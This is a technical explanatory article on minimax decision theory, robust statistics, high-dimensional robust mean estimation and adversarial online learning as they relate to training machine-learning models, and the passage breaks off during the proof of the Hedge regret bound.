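# Minimax, robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization in machine learning

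## Average case, worst case and regret

Minimax methods in machine learning optimize a model's worst-case performance, whereas ordinary training optimizes its average performance. Most of these methods come from three fields. Robust statistics deals with estimation when some of the data are bad. Adversarial online learning deals with prediction one round at a time, where an opponent may choose every case. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares a model for test data that follow a different distribution from the training data. Developers train large language models mainly to minimize average loss, and still rarely use explicit worst-case objectives. But parts of the older theory appear in standard optimizers, gradient clipping, and the fitting of scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

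### Loss, risk and the average

A loss is the penalty for one error. For a price forecast it might be the squared difference between the forecast and the price; for a language model it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. Risk is the expected loss under a given distribution $P$ of cases. For a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

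Since $P$ is unknown, empirical risk minimization (ERM) uses the data instead and minimizes the average loss over $n$ examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)$. Its theoretical basis is stochastic programming, the optimization of expected outcomes, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) dates to independent papers by Beale and Dantzig in 1955.

An average weights each kind of case by its frequency. If legal questions make up 1% of the training data, a model can be very bad at them with little effect on its average loss. The developer may want exactly this weighting, but it causes problems if the data misrepresent $P$, if the model is later used on data from a distribution other than $P$, or if a failure on a rare case matters more than a failure on a common one.

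### Statistics as a game against nature

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to make decisions when no single distribution can be trusted. Schneeweiss (2005) describes his framework in *Abraham Wald*. It consists of an unknown state of the world $\theta$ (here not a model's parameters), a decision $d$, and a loss $W(\theta, d)$. A decision function $\delta$ assigns a decision to each possible sample of data, and its risk $r(\theta, \delta)$ is its average loss over the samples that state $\theta$ can produce.

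One decision function may have lower risk than another in some states and higher risk in others, so risk alone does not rank them. A statistician with a prior distribution over the states can average the risk across them. For a statistician without a prior, Wald proposed the minimax rule in 1939, which chooses the $\delta$ that minimizes $\max_\theta r(\theta, \delta)$. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Wald later took from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on games the idea of treating the problem as a zero-sum game between the statistician and Nature, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, then proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions.

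In a 1950 passage quoted by Giocoli, Wald argued that an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice may reasonably "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk", though he did not think that nature was hostile.

The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a developer must release one of two models. Condition 1 might be questions in English, and condition 2 questions in a language with little training text. The developer expects 90% of questions to fall under condition 1.

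| | Loss in condition 1 | Loss in condition 2 | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 | 3 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 6 | 4 |

A has a much lower average loss than B. A developer who follows minimax compares only their worst-case losses, 9 for A and 6 for B, and releases B. This choice reduces the loss on one question in ten from 9 to 6, but raises it from 1 to 5 on the other nine.

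The last column measures regret, which is the loss incurred minus the loss of the best alternative chosen in hindsight. In condition 1 the best available loss is 1, so A has regret 0 and B has regret 4. In condition 2 the best available loss is 6, so A has regret 3 and B has regret 0. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again A, since its largest regret is 3 and B's is 4. Condition 2 is hard for both models, and only 3 of A's 9 points of loss there were avoidable.

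### Savage's version

The regret rule comes from Leonard Savage, who had worked alongside Wald during the war and reviewed Wald's book in 1951. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revision of a 1954 book, Savage (1972) defines regret as the difference between what a person could have earned by knowing the true state and what the chosen act earns in that state. Savage called this difference "loss" because "regret" seemed "charged with emotion", but the term is confusing for modern readers.

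Savage thought minimax on raw loss was untenable for statistics, and he illustrated why with a ladder that its owner suspects is defective. Throwing the ladder away and buying another means a loss of 1 whether or not it is defective. Using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Discarding it is the minimax choice, because the loss is never more than 1. Suppose the owner can also test the ladder for free. If the test could ever pass a defective ladder, using the ladder after a pass would have a worst expected loss above 1. The owner would therefore discard the ladder whatever the test showed, however accurate the test was otherwise.

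The test is useful when choices are judged by regret. Discarding a sound ladder loses 2 more than using it, and using a defective one loses 9 more than discarding it, so the regrets are 2 and 9. If the test is right 95% of the time, an owner who follows it has an expected regret of 0.45 when the ladder is defective and 0.10 when it is sound. An owner who always discards has a regret of 2 when the ladder is sound. Savage argued that people believed minimax treats nature as malevolent because they confused raw loss with regret, though by 1971 he had turned against minimax rules as well.

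Unlike average or worst-case loss, a model's regret depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose we add to the table a model C with losses 11 and 2. The best available loss in condition 2 falls from 6 to 2, so A's worst regret rises to 7, while B's stays at 4 and C's is 10. The regret rule now favours B over A, even though nobody would release C. Any measure that compares a model with a reference depends in the same way on the choice of reference.

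### The minimax theorem

In a game, a saddle point is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The table of raw losses has a saddle point at model B and condition 2, because the loss of 6 there is the highest in B's row and the lowest in its column. The table of regrets has no saddle point. If the developer chooses A, the opponent prefers condition 2, but then the developer prefers B, the opponent switches to condition 1, and the developer returns to A. The order of play therefore affects the regret. A developer who chooses first can limit it to 3, while one who sees the condition first can limit it to 0.

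John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomization closes this gap. Let the learner draw an option with probabilities $f$ and the opponent draw a condition with probabilities $g$, and write $L(f,g)$ for the expected loss. For every finite table,

$$\min_f \max_g L(f,g) = \max_g \min_f L(f,g).$$

The right side can never exceed the left, for any function at all; the theorem is that they are equal. The optimal pair $(f^*, g^*)$ is then a saddle point, meaning that $L(f^*, g) \le L(f^*, g^*) \le L(f, g^*)$ for every $f$ and $g$. In the table of regrets the developer releases A with probability 4/7, the opponent picks condition 1 with probability 3/7, and both can guarantee an expected regret of 12/7, or about 1.71. (Prediction algorithms with low regret yield a proof of the theorem.)

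A minimax policy may involve drawing lots, as statisticians do whenever they draw a random sample. In a puzzle of Savage's, there are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and a player has to name the odd coin's type. The penalty for a wrong guess is 8, so guessing either type with equal probability gives an expected regret of 4. The player may inspect one coin for a fee of 1. Always inspecting the first coin doesn't help in the worst case, because that coin may be the odd one, and the fee raises the lowest achievable maximum expected regret to 5. If the player instead inspects a coin at random and guesses the opposite type, the guess is wrong one time in three. The expected regret is then 3⅔, including the fee, and no other policy has a lower maximum.

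The opponent's 3/7 is also the share of condition 1 questions at which A and B have the same average loss. A is better on average when the share is higher, and B when it is lower. More generally, Schneeweiss notes that under suitable conditions a minimax solution is also the best solution on average for one particular prior, the least favourable one. Guarding against the worst case therefore amounts to averaging under a pessimistic distribution, which is difficult to find in practice.

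Later versions of the theorem cover continuous choices, typically where the loss is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the opponent's. Concavity always holds when the opponent picks a distribution, because expected loss is linear in the distribution. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not directly apply to training a single network.

### Three opponents

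The first opponent corrupts the data. In the contamination model of robust statistics, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution $Q$ that the learner knows nothing about, and the rest comes from the clean distribution $P$. The learner sees draws from $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$ but still aims to do well on $P$.

A second opponent picks the sequence. In each round $t$ the learner commits to a choice $\theta_t$, the opponent reveals a loss function $\ell_t$, and the learner pays $\ell_t(\theta_t)$. No distribution need lie behind the sequence at all. Since a hostile sequence can make every choice look bad, the usual yardstick is regret against the best single choice for the whole sequence:

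$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta).$$

This is Savage's idea with the entire sequence as the state of the world.

The remaining opponent picks the test distribution, from within an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ that the developer specifies. DRO minimizes the largest expected loss over that set:

$$\min_\theta \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

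If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the distribution of the training examples, the problem is ERM again. Otherwise, the choice depends on how wide the set is. Suppose the developer in the example allows any share of condition 1 between 80% and 95%. The worst average loss is then 2.6 for A and 5.2 for B, both at 80%, so even a cautious developer releases A. B becomes the choice only when the set includes shares below 3/7, about 43%. If the developer allows every mixture of the two conditions, the problem is plain minimax again. Group DRO allows every mixture of named groups of data. Savage had a forerunner of it, a rule for committees that picks the act whose largest regret, as judged by any one member, is smallest. Under this rule, an opinion has the same weight however many members hold it.

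Corruption and a changed test distribution are easy to confuse, because both make the training data differ from the test data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) treats them as steps in a sequence: contamination turns the clean distribution into the training distribution, sampling produces a finite data set from it, and a shift then makes the test distribution differ from that data set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by whether they happen before or after the decision is made. Robust statistics corrects for corruption that happened before the decision, which leads to an optimistic min-min problem, whereas DRO hedges against a shift that happens afterward, which leads to a pessimistic min-max problem.

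Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization can treat the same example in opposite ways. Suppose nine training examples have loss 1 and a tenth has loss 21, so the average is 3. A statistician who suspects that a tenth of the data is corrupt may drop the outlier and report 1. A developer who fears that such cases will be twice as common once the model is in use doubles the outlier's weight and reports 5. Deciding who is right requires knowing where the outlier came from, which can't be determined from the ten losses alone.

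### Where the opponents meet a frontier model

Developers make a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in stages. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens. These come from a data mixture of web text, code, papers and other sources, in proportions that the developers set, often after trials on small proxy models. Post-training then turns the network into a usable assistant or agent. It uses worked examples, comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a test or that a grader rates highly. Throughout the process, the developers evaluate the model on sets of tasks and use the scores to choose among versions and decide on release.

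Corruption can enter through planted web pages, mislabelled comparisons, or faulty tests that reward wrong code. The test distribution is uncertain at every stage, because users' requests never exactly match the pretraining mixture or the evaluation tasks, and some languages and subjects are scarce in both. It is less obvious where an opponent could pick the sequence of data. Developers generally shuffle pretraining data, so nobody orders them against the learner, although the classical guarantees for several standard optimizers cover a hostile order. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the data the model generates next. After release, people who try to break a model's safeguards adapt each attempt to the last refusal, which makes them close to the opponent in the theory.

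Evidence on whether worst-case methods help comes in three forms. Theorems give guarantees that hold under their assumptions, but the assumptions (a known $\varepsilon$, a convex loss, an ambiguity set that contains the true test distribution) may fail for a large network. Controlled experiments train the same network on the same data with and without a worst-case objective. They test the methods on real networks, but usually at a small fraction of frontier scale, and their results can depend on how carefully the experimenters tuned the ordinary baseline. Published training recipes and evaluation reports show what developers adopted at full scale but seldom explain why, and a method's absence from a report is weak evidence that the developers never tried it.

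## Theorems on contaminated data

Statisticians often assume that errors follow a normal distribution, mainly because this simplifies the mathematics. The assumption is only approximately true, and small departures from it can make the sample mean very inaccurate. In a 1964 paper, Peter Huber treated the estimation of a location parameter, the centre of a distribution, under such departures as a minimax problem. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of robust statistics because it contained the first general mathematical definition of a model that holds approximately.

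### Huber's estimator

Huber applied the contamination model to readings scattered around an unknown centre. Measured from that centre, they follow the distribution

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\Phi + \varepsilon H,$$

where the clean distribution $\Phi$ is the standard normal and the contamination $H$ can be any symmetric distribution. The statistician knows $\varepsilon$.

The sample mean of $n$ readings has variance $A/n$, where $A = (1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_H[x^2]$. On clean data $A$ is 1. If 5% of the readings come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, $A$ is 5.95, and the statistician needs about six times as many readings for the same accuracy. The opponent can make $A$ arbitrarily large by choosing a wider $H$.

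Huber looked for something better among M-estimators, which choose the value $T$ that minimizes $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$ for some function $\rho$. Squared error gives the mean and absolute error gives the median. The derivative $\psi = \rho'$, the score function, measures how hard a reading pulls on the estimate, and $T$ is the point where the pulls cancel, $\sum_i \psi(x_i - T) = 0$. For symmetric $F$ and large $n$ the variance of $T$ is about $V/n$, where

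$$V(\psi, F) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_F[\psi^2]}{(\mathbb{E}_F[\psi'])^2}.$$

The $\psi$ with the smallest worst-case $V$ comes from what is now called the Huber loss,

$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases} t^2/2 & \text{if } |t| \le k, \\ k|t| - k^2/2 & \text{if } |t| > k. \end{cases}$$

Its score function is $\psi(t) = \max(-k, \min(k, t))$. A reading's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate, as with the mean, up to a distance of $k$, and stays constant beyond that.

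Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, derives this as the statistician's half of a saddle point. The opponent's half is the least favourable distribution, whose density is

$$f_0(x) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\rho(x)}.$$

It is normal in the centre and has exponential tails beyond $\pm k$. The density must integrate to one, which ties the threshold to the level of contamination:

$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} = \int_{-k}^{k} \varphi(x)\,dx + \frac{2\varphi(k)}{k},$$

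with $\varphi$ the standard normal density. The threshold $k$ is about 1.95 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 1.40 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 1.14 when $\varepsilon = 0.10$.

To check that this is a saddle point, suppose first that the opponent uses $f_0$. The maximum-likelihood estimator for $f_0$ minimizes $-\sum_i \log f_0(x_i - T)$, which equals $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$ plus a constant, so it is Huber's estimator. When the density is known, maximum likelihood has the lowest possible large-sample variance, so the statistician can't gain by switching. Now suppose the statistician uses the clipped $\psi$. A bad reading beyond $\pm k$ adds $k^2$ to the numerator of $V$, the most that any reading can add, and nothing to the denominator, because $\psi$ is flat there. All the contamination in $f_0$ already lies beyond $\pm k$, so the opponent can't increase $V$ by changing it.

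Exponential tails are fairly light for a worst case, but bad readings do more harm when they could be genuine. If the opponent put them much farther out, a statistician who knew this could recognize and discard them.

The estimator that protects against 5% contamination has a worst-case $V$ of 1.26. On clean data its $V$ is 1.05, only 5% more than the mean's.

Suppose nine readings are 10 and one is 100, with errors of scale 1. The mean is 19 and the median is 10. Huber's estimate with $k = 1.4$ solves $9(10 - T) + 1.4 = 0$, which gives about 10.16. It would be the same if the last reading were a million. If the last reading were 11, no reading would be far enough from the estimate to be clipped, and the estimate would equal the mean, 10.1.

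The clipping threshold depends on the scale, which is rarely known in practice. The standard deviation of these ten readings is 28.5, almost entirely because of the outlier. Using it as the scale would raise the threshold from 1.4 to about 40 and give an estimate of 14.4. The scale therefore needs a robust estimate too.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that $H$ is symmetric, because faulty readings often err in one direction. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated normal data with some readings replaced by 4, and computed the usual 95% confidence intervals around Huber's estimate. With 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time for samples of 20, but only 39% for samples of 200. The bad readings shift the estimate by about 0.18 whatever the sample size, but with 200 readings the interval extends only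 about 0.175 to either side, so it usually misses the true centre.

Huber showed that the median is minimax for bias alone. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, one-sided contamination can shift the median by at most 0.066 and the Huber estimate with $k = 1.4$ by at most 0.088. Fraiman and colleagues minimized the width of an interval that allows for both bias and variance. The best score function was almost identical to a Huber function with a lower threshold. For 95% intervals and 10% contamination, the threshold falls from 0.79 with 20 readings to 0.34 with 500, so the estimator moves towards the median as the sample grows.

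### Influence function and breakdown point

In a 1968 thesis Frank Hampel proposed to measure robustness by the effect of individual readings. Let $T(F)$ be the value that an estimator approaches with unlimited data from $F$, and mix in a small fraction $t$ of readings that all equal $x$ (written $\Delta_x$). The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T((1-t)F + t\Delta_x) - T(F)}{t}.$$

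For a distribution centred at zero, the contaminated mean is $tx$, so its influence is $x$, which is unbounded. The influence of the median at the standard normal is $\pm 1/(2\varphi(0))$, or about $\pm 1.25$, and depends only on whether $x$ is above or below the median. The influence of an M-estimator is $\psi(x)/\mathbb{E}[\psi']$. With Huber's $\psi$, the denominator is the share of clean readings within $\pm k$, which is 0.84 for the standard normal at $k = 1.4$.

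The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad reading can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is effectively 0. The median has a breakdown point of one half, as does the Huber estimator when the scale is known. If four of the ten readings in the example were a million and six were 10, the Huber estimate would be 10.93, because the six good readings can pull harder than the four bad ones. With five of each, the pulls of the two groups cancel at almost any value between them.

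| | Mean | Median | Huber, $k = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the ten readings | 19 | 10 | 10.16 |
| Influence of a reading at $x$ | $x$ | $1.25\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$ | $\psi(x)/0.84$ |
| Largest influence | unlimited | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Breakdown point | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $V$ on clean normal data | 1 | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| Worst $V$, 5% symmetric contamination | unlimited | 1.74 | 1.26 |

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite. The influence function is more useful for small contamination, since $\varepsilon$ times the largest influence approximates the worst bias. For the Huber estimator at 5% contamination, this approximation is 0.083, close to the true worst bias of 0.088. Hampel also found that Huber's estimator has the lowest variance on clean normal data among M-estimators whose largest influence stays under a given limit, so two different definitions of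 robustness lead to the same estimator.

### The problem in high dimensions

A data point in machine learning may have thousands of coordinates. Suppose the clean points come from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. Without contamination, the Euclidean distance between the average of $n$ points and $\mu$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Recent work usually allows a stronger opponent than Huber's. Huber's opponent adds bad points without seeing the good ones. In the strong contamination model, the opponent inspects all $n$ clean points and then replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with any points it likes, so it can also do damage by choosing which good points to remove.

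Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.05. A typical clean point lies about 100 from $\mu$, since each coordinate contributes about 1 to the squared distance. The opponent puts every bad point at $\mu + (1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. These points also lie 100 from $\mu$, and none of their coordinates is unusual, so no bad point looks like an outlier on its own. But together they move the mean by 0.05 in every coordinate, a total distance of 5. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a larger total error of about 6.6, because each median is off by about 0.066.

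The coordinatewise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) both have error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in general. To define the Tukey median, score each point by the smallest share of the data that any plane through it cuts off. The Tukey median is the point with the highest score. Its error is of order $\varepsilon$ in any dimension, given enough data, but it is NP-hard to compute. The running time that Loh gives is of order $n^{d-1}$, which is about $2 \times 10^{24}$ steps for 500 points in ten dimensions.

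No method can achieve an error of smaller order than $\varepsilon$, even against Huber's weaker opponent. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that if two normal distributions have means about $\varepsilon$ apart, the opponent can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No method can then tell them apart, so the error from contamination does not vanish as the sample grows.

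### Filtering

Until 2016, every known efficient algorithm had an error that included a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) and *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) independently removed most of that factor. Both used the fact that bad points cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance in some direction.

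Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$ in some direction. Those points must lie, on average, about $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the true mean in that direction, so they add at least about $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance along it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a shift of 1 adds about 20 to a variance that should be 1. In the 10,000-dimensional example, each coordinate still has a variance of about 1, but the variance along the diagonal direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ is about 476.

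The filter of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project all the points onto that direction, remove those that lie too far out, and start again.

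A point is "too far out" if it lies beyond a threshold past which there are many more points than expected under a normal distribution. Such a threshold must exist, because the good points alone cannot account for the extra variance. In Diakonikolas and Kane's version of the proof, at least two thirds of the points removed in each round are bad, so the algorithm runs out of bad points before it has removed many good ones. It can safely stop once no direction has excess variance, because the remaining bad points cannot have moved the mean far.

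The filter does not need to find every bad point. If an opponent scatters bad points at distance 100 in random directions, they may look exactly like good ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel.

Lai and colleagues proceed differently. They begin by discarding, or giving less weight to, points that are very far from the rest. The direction of largest variance may still be a decoy, because the opponent can place a few points on opposite sides of the mean to inflate the variance there while the other bad points shift the mean elsewhere. So the algorithm keeps the whole half of the directions with the largest variance. In the other half the sample mean is already accurate. The algorithm then repeats the procedure within the high-variance half, and takes an ordinary median once a single dimension is left. With 10,000 dimensions this takes about 14 halvings. Lai and colleagues ran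 their code on 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop. (The filter deals with decoys by removing them and looking again.)

For normal data with equal variance in all directions, the halving method has an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d}$, and the filter has an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which does not depend on the dimension. Other assumptions about the clean data give other rates:

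| Clean distribution | Lowest possible error | Error of efficient algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Tails no heavier than normal, variance 1 in every direction | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Bounded $p$-th moments, variance 1 in every direction | $\varepsilon^{1-1/p}$ | $\varepsilon^{1-1/p}$ |
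| Variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction | $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |

These are orders of magnitude, for samples large enough that ordinary sampling error is negligible. The gap in the first row is small, with an extra factor of about 1.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, before constants. It is probably also unavoidable against the strong opponent. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2016) that any algorithm that uses the data only through estimates of averages, as most standard techniques do, needs more than polynomial time to achieve a substantially smaller error. Against Huber's weaker opponent, a more elaborate filter reaches an error of order $\varepsilon$.

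*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) extended the filter's guarantees to weaker assumptions about the clean data and tested the algorithms on synthetic and real data.

### Heavy tails

Even without corruption, a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution sometimes contains a huge value, and the sample mean is then far off. Suppose we know only that the variance is $\sigma^2$, and we want an error bound that fails with probability at most $\delta$. For the sample mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$, and some distributions come close to this bound. For normal data the error is only of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$.

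The median-of-means estimator achieves the better rate without assuming normality. It divides the data at random into $b$ blocks, averages each block, and returns the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average has at most a one in four chance of missing the true mean by more than $2\sigma\sqrt{b/n}$. The median can miss by that much only if at least half the blocks do, and the probability of this is at most $e^{-b/8}$. With $b = \lceil 8\log(1/\delta) \rceil$ blocks, the error is therefore at most

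$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4\lceil 8\log(1/\delta)\rceil}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 10,000 readings and a failure probability of one in a million, this is $0.21\sigma$, whereas Chebyshev's bound for the sample mean is $10\sigma$.

Median-of-means also tolerates some corruption, because each bad reading can spoil only one block. In one dimension, the problem is now close to solved. *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* (2026) describes an efficient estimator that withstands adversarial corruption and has optimal error, even in the leading constant. Loh notes that in many dimensions, the version of median-of-means with the optimal rate again requires too much computation.

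### What the theorems assume

All of these guarantees require an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, the fraction of bad data. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance when the bad data are, say, web pages planted to poison a language model. But the limit need not be exact. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues show that one can run their algorithm with a range of values for $\varepsilon$ and select among the results.

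The guarantees also require a well-behaved clean distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example in which robust estimation is impossible. Each distribution in a family has one value that equals the mean and occurs with probability $\varepsilon$, and no other value repeats. With clean data the mean is easy to find, because it is the first value to appear twice. An opponent who can alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data can delete every copy of that value. More generally, a small cluster of unusual but genuine examples can inflate the variance just as planted data would, so a filter designed for normal data may remove the cluster.

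Training a model also involves estimating a mean, because each step of gradient descent follows the average of the gradients for individual examples. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that replacing this average with a robust mean estimator can make many learning methods robust. This is a problem for large networks, because the standard theorem for normal-like data requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ points, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ gradients, ignoring constants. Fewer are needed if most of the variation lies in a few directions, since the sharpest bounds replace $d$ with an effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction.

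### Open problems settled in 2025 and 2026

Several theoretical questions have recently been answered, some with help from AI. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) describes the problem of estimating a density when an opponent may shift the observations by a limited amount, measured by Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another). In 2023, Dobriban and a co-author found upper and lower bounds that did not match. They later derived the exact minimax rate with crucial help from GPT-5 Pro, which suggested calculations and techniques unfamiliar to them. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) used OpenAI's tools to refine arguments and check constants in some of its proofs. *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists the theoretical computer science results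 that OpenAI released in October 2026, but none of the 40 groups of papers is about robust mean estimation.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) answers an open question about a more restricted opponent, whose bad points must come from shifted copies of the clean distribution. Under this restriction, the error can sometimes shrink to zero as the data grow, which is impossible in Huber's model. The paper characterizes how much data this takes.

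*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) is the most recent advance on the problem the filter solves. Earlier efficient algorithms typically required knowledge of how heavy the clean distribution's tails were. The paper proves that several simple algorithms reach the optimal rate without this knowledge, provided that somewhat less than a third of the data are bad and that either the covariance is known or the variance is equal in all directions. When the covariance is unknown, their error is still of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, even if the clean data have bounded $p$-th moments for some $p > 2$, which would in principle permit $\varepsilon^{1-1/p}$. With $p = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, these rates are 0.22 and 0.11, before constants. Some slower methods do better under stronger assumptions and with far more data, but there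 is evidence that no efficient algorithm can close the gap in general.

These algorithms gradually reduce the weights of suspicious points instead of deleting them. In each round, they find the direction of largest variance and lower the weights of points that lie far out along it. One of them is Hedge, a method from online learning that multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the latest loss. Its original guarantees hold for any sequence of losses, even one chosen by an opponent.

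## Theorems on adversarial sequences

Hedge comes from online learning, in which the learner makes one choice per round and then sees the loss for every available choice. The losses may come from a fixed distribution, a drifting market, or an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and wants it to fail. The theorems assume only that the size or slope of the losses is bounded, so they hold however the losses arise.

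### Regret as the target

Total loss is a poor measure of a learner's performance because an adversarial sequence can make every choice incur a high loss. It is a poor measure even when the sequence is random. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) starts from a game in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round, and its loss is the squared distance to the true number. If the true numbers are random draws with variance $\sigma^2$, even a learner who knows the distribution has an expected total loss of $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds. Regret removes this unavoidable part by subtracting the total loss of the best fixed guess in hindsight.

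When losses lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed $T$, so a bound proportional to $T$ is usually trivial. As *Lectures on optimization* (2026) explains, a bound that grows more slowly than $T$ indicates that the learner has learned from past mistakes. The learner's average loss per round then approaches that of the best fixed choice, or falls below it.

In the guessing game, the learner can guess the average of the numbers so far. This is an example of follow-the-leader, which always plays the choice with the lowest total loss in past rounds. Its regret in this game is at most $4 + 4\ln T$, about 41 after 10,000 rounds, even if the opponent sees each guess before picking the number. The proof uses an observation that James Hannan made in 1957: a learner who could include the current round's loss before following the leader would have no regret. The real learner is one round behind, so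 its regret is at most the extra loss caused by that delay. This extra loss is small because the $t$-th number moves the average by at most $1/t$.

Follow-the-leader, which picks the choice with the lowest total past loss, fails when that choice can change sharply between rounds. Suppose the choices $\theta$ run from −1 to 1 and the loss in round $t$ is $z_t\theta$, where $z_t$ takes the values −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. After each round, the values of $z$ so far sum to −0.5 or 0.5, so follow-the-leader picks one end of the range, where the next loss is highest. It loses 1 in every round after the first, whereas a learner who always chose 0 would lose nothing.

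### Why the learner must randomize

Suppose that in each round the learner has to pick one of $N$ options, called experts, such as the forecasts of $N$ models. If the learner's rule is deterministic, the opponent can work out the next pick and give that expert a loss of 1 and the others 0. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$. The experts' losses also add up to $T$, so at least one expert has lost no more than $T/N$. With ten experts, the regret is therefore at least 90% of $T$, its maximum possible value.

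A learner avoids this problem by drawing an expert at random, provided that the opponent must set the losses before the draw, even if the opponent knows the probabilities. If the learner picks expert $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected loss is $\sum_i p_i \ell_i$. This is linear in the probabilities, so choosing from a list of experts becomes a convex problem.

### The Hedge bound

Hedge gives every expert a weight of 1 at the start. In round $t$ it picks expert $i$ with probability $p_{t,i} = w_{t,i}/W_t$, where $W_t$ is the total weight. Once the losses are known, it updates the weights with a learning rate $\eta > 0$:

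$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}.$$

Orabona traces the method to work by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth, and the name Hedge to Freund and Schapire in 1995. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls Hedge's low regret perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning.

The proof bounds the final total weight from both sides. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best expert and $L_H$ the expected total loss of Hedge. The final total weight is at least the best expert's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. For the other side, note that each round multiplies the total weight by $\sum_i p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that this factor is at most $\exp(-\eta \sum_i p_{t,i}\ell_{t,i} + \eta^2/8)$. The total weight starts at $N$, so after $T$ rounds

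$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le W_{T+1} \le N e^{-\eta L_H + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

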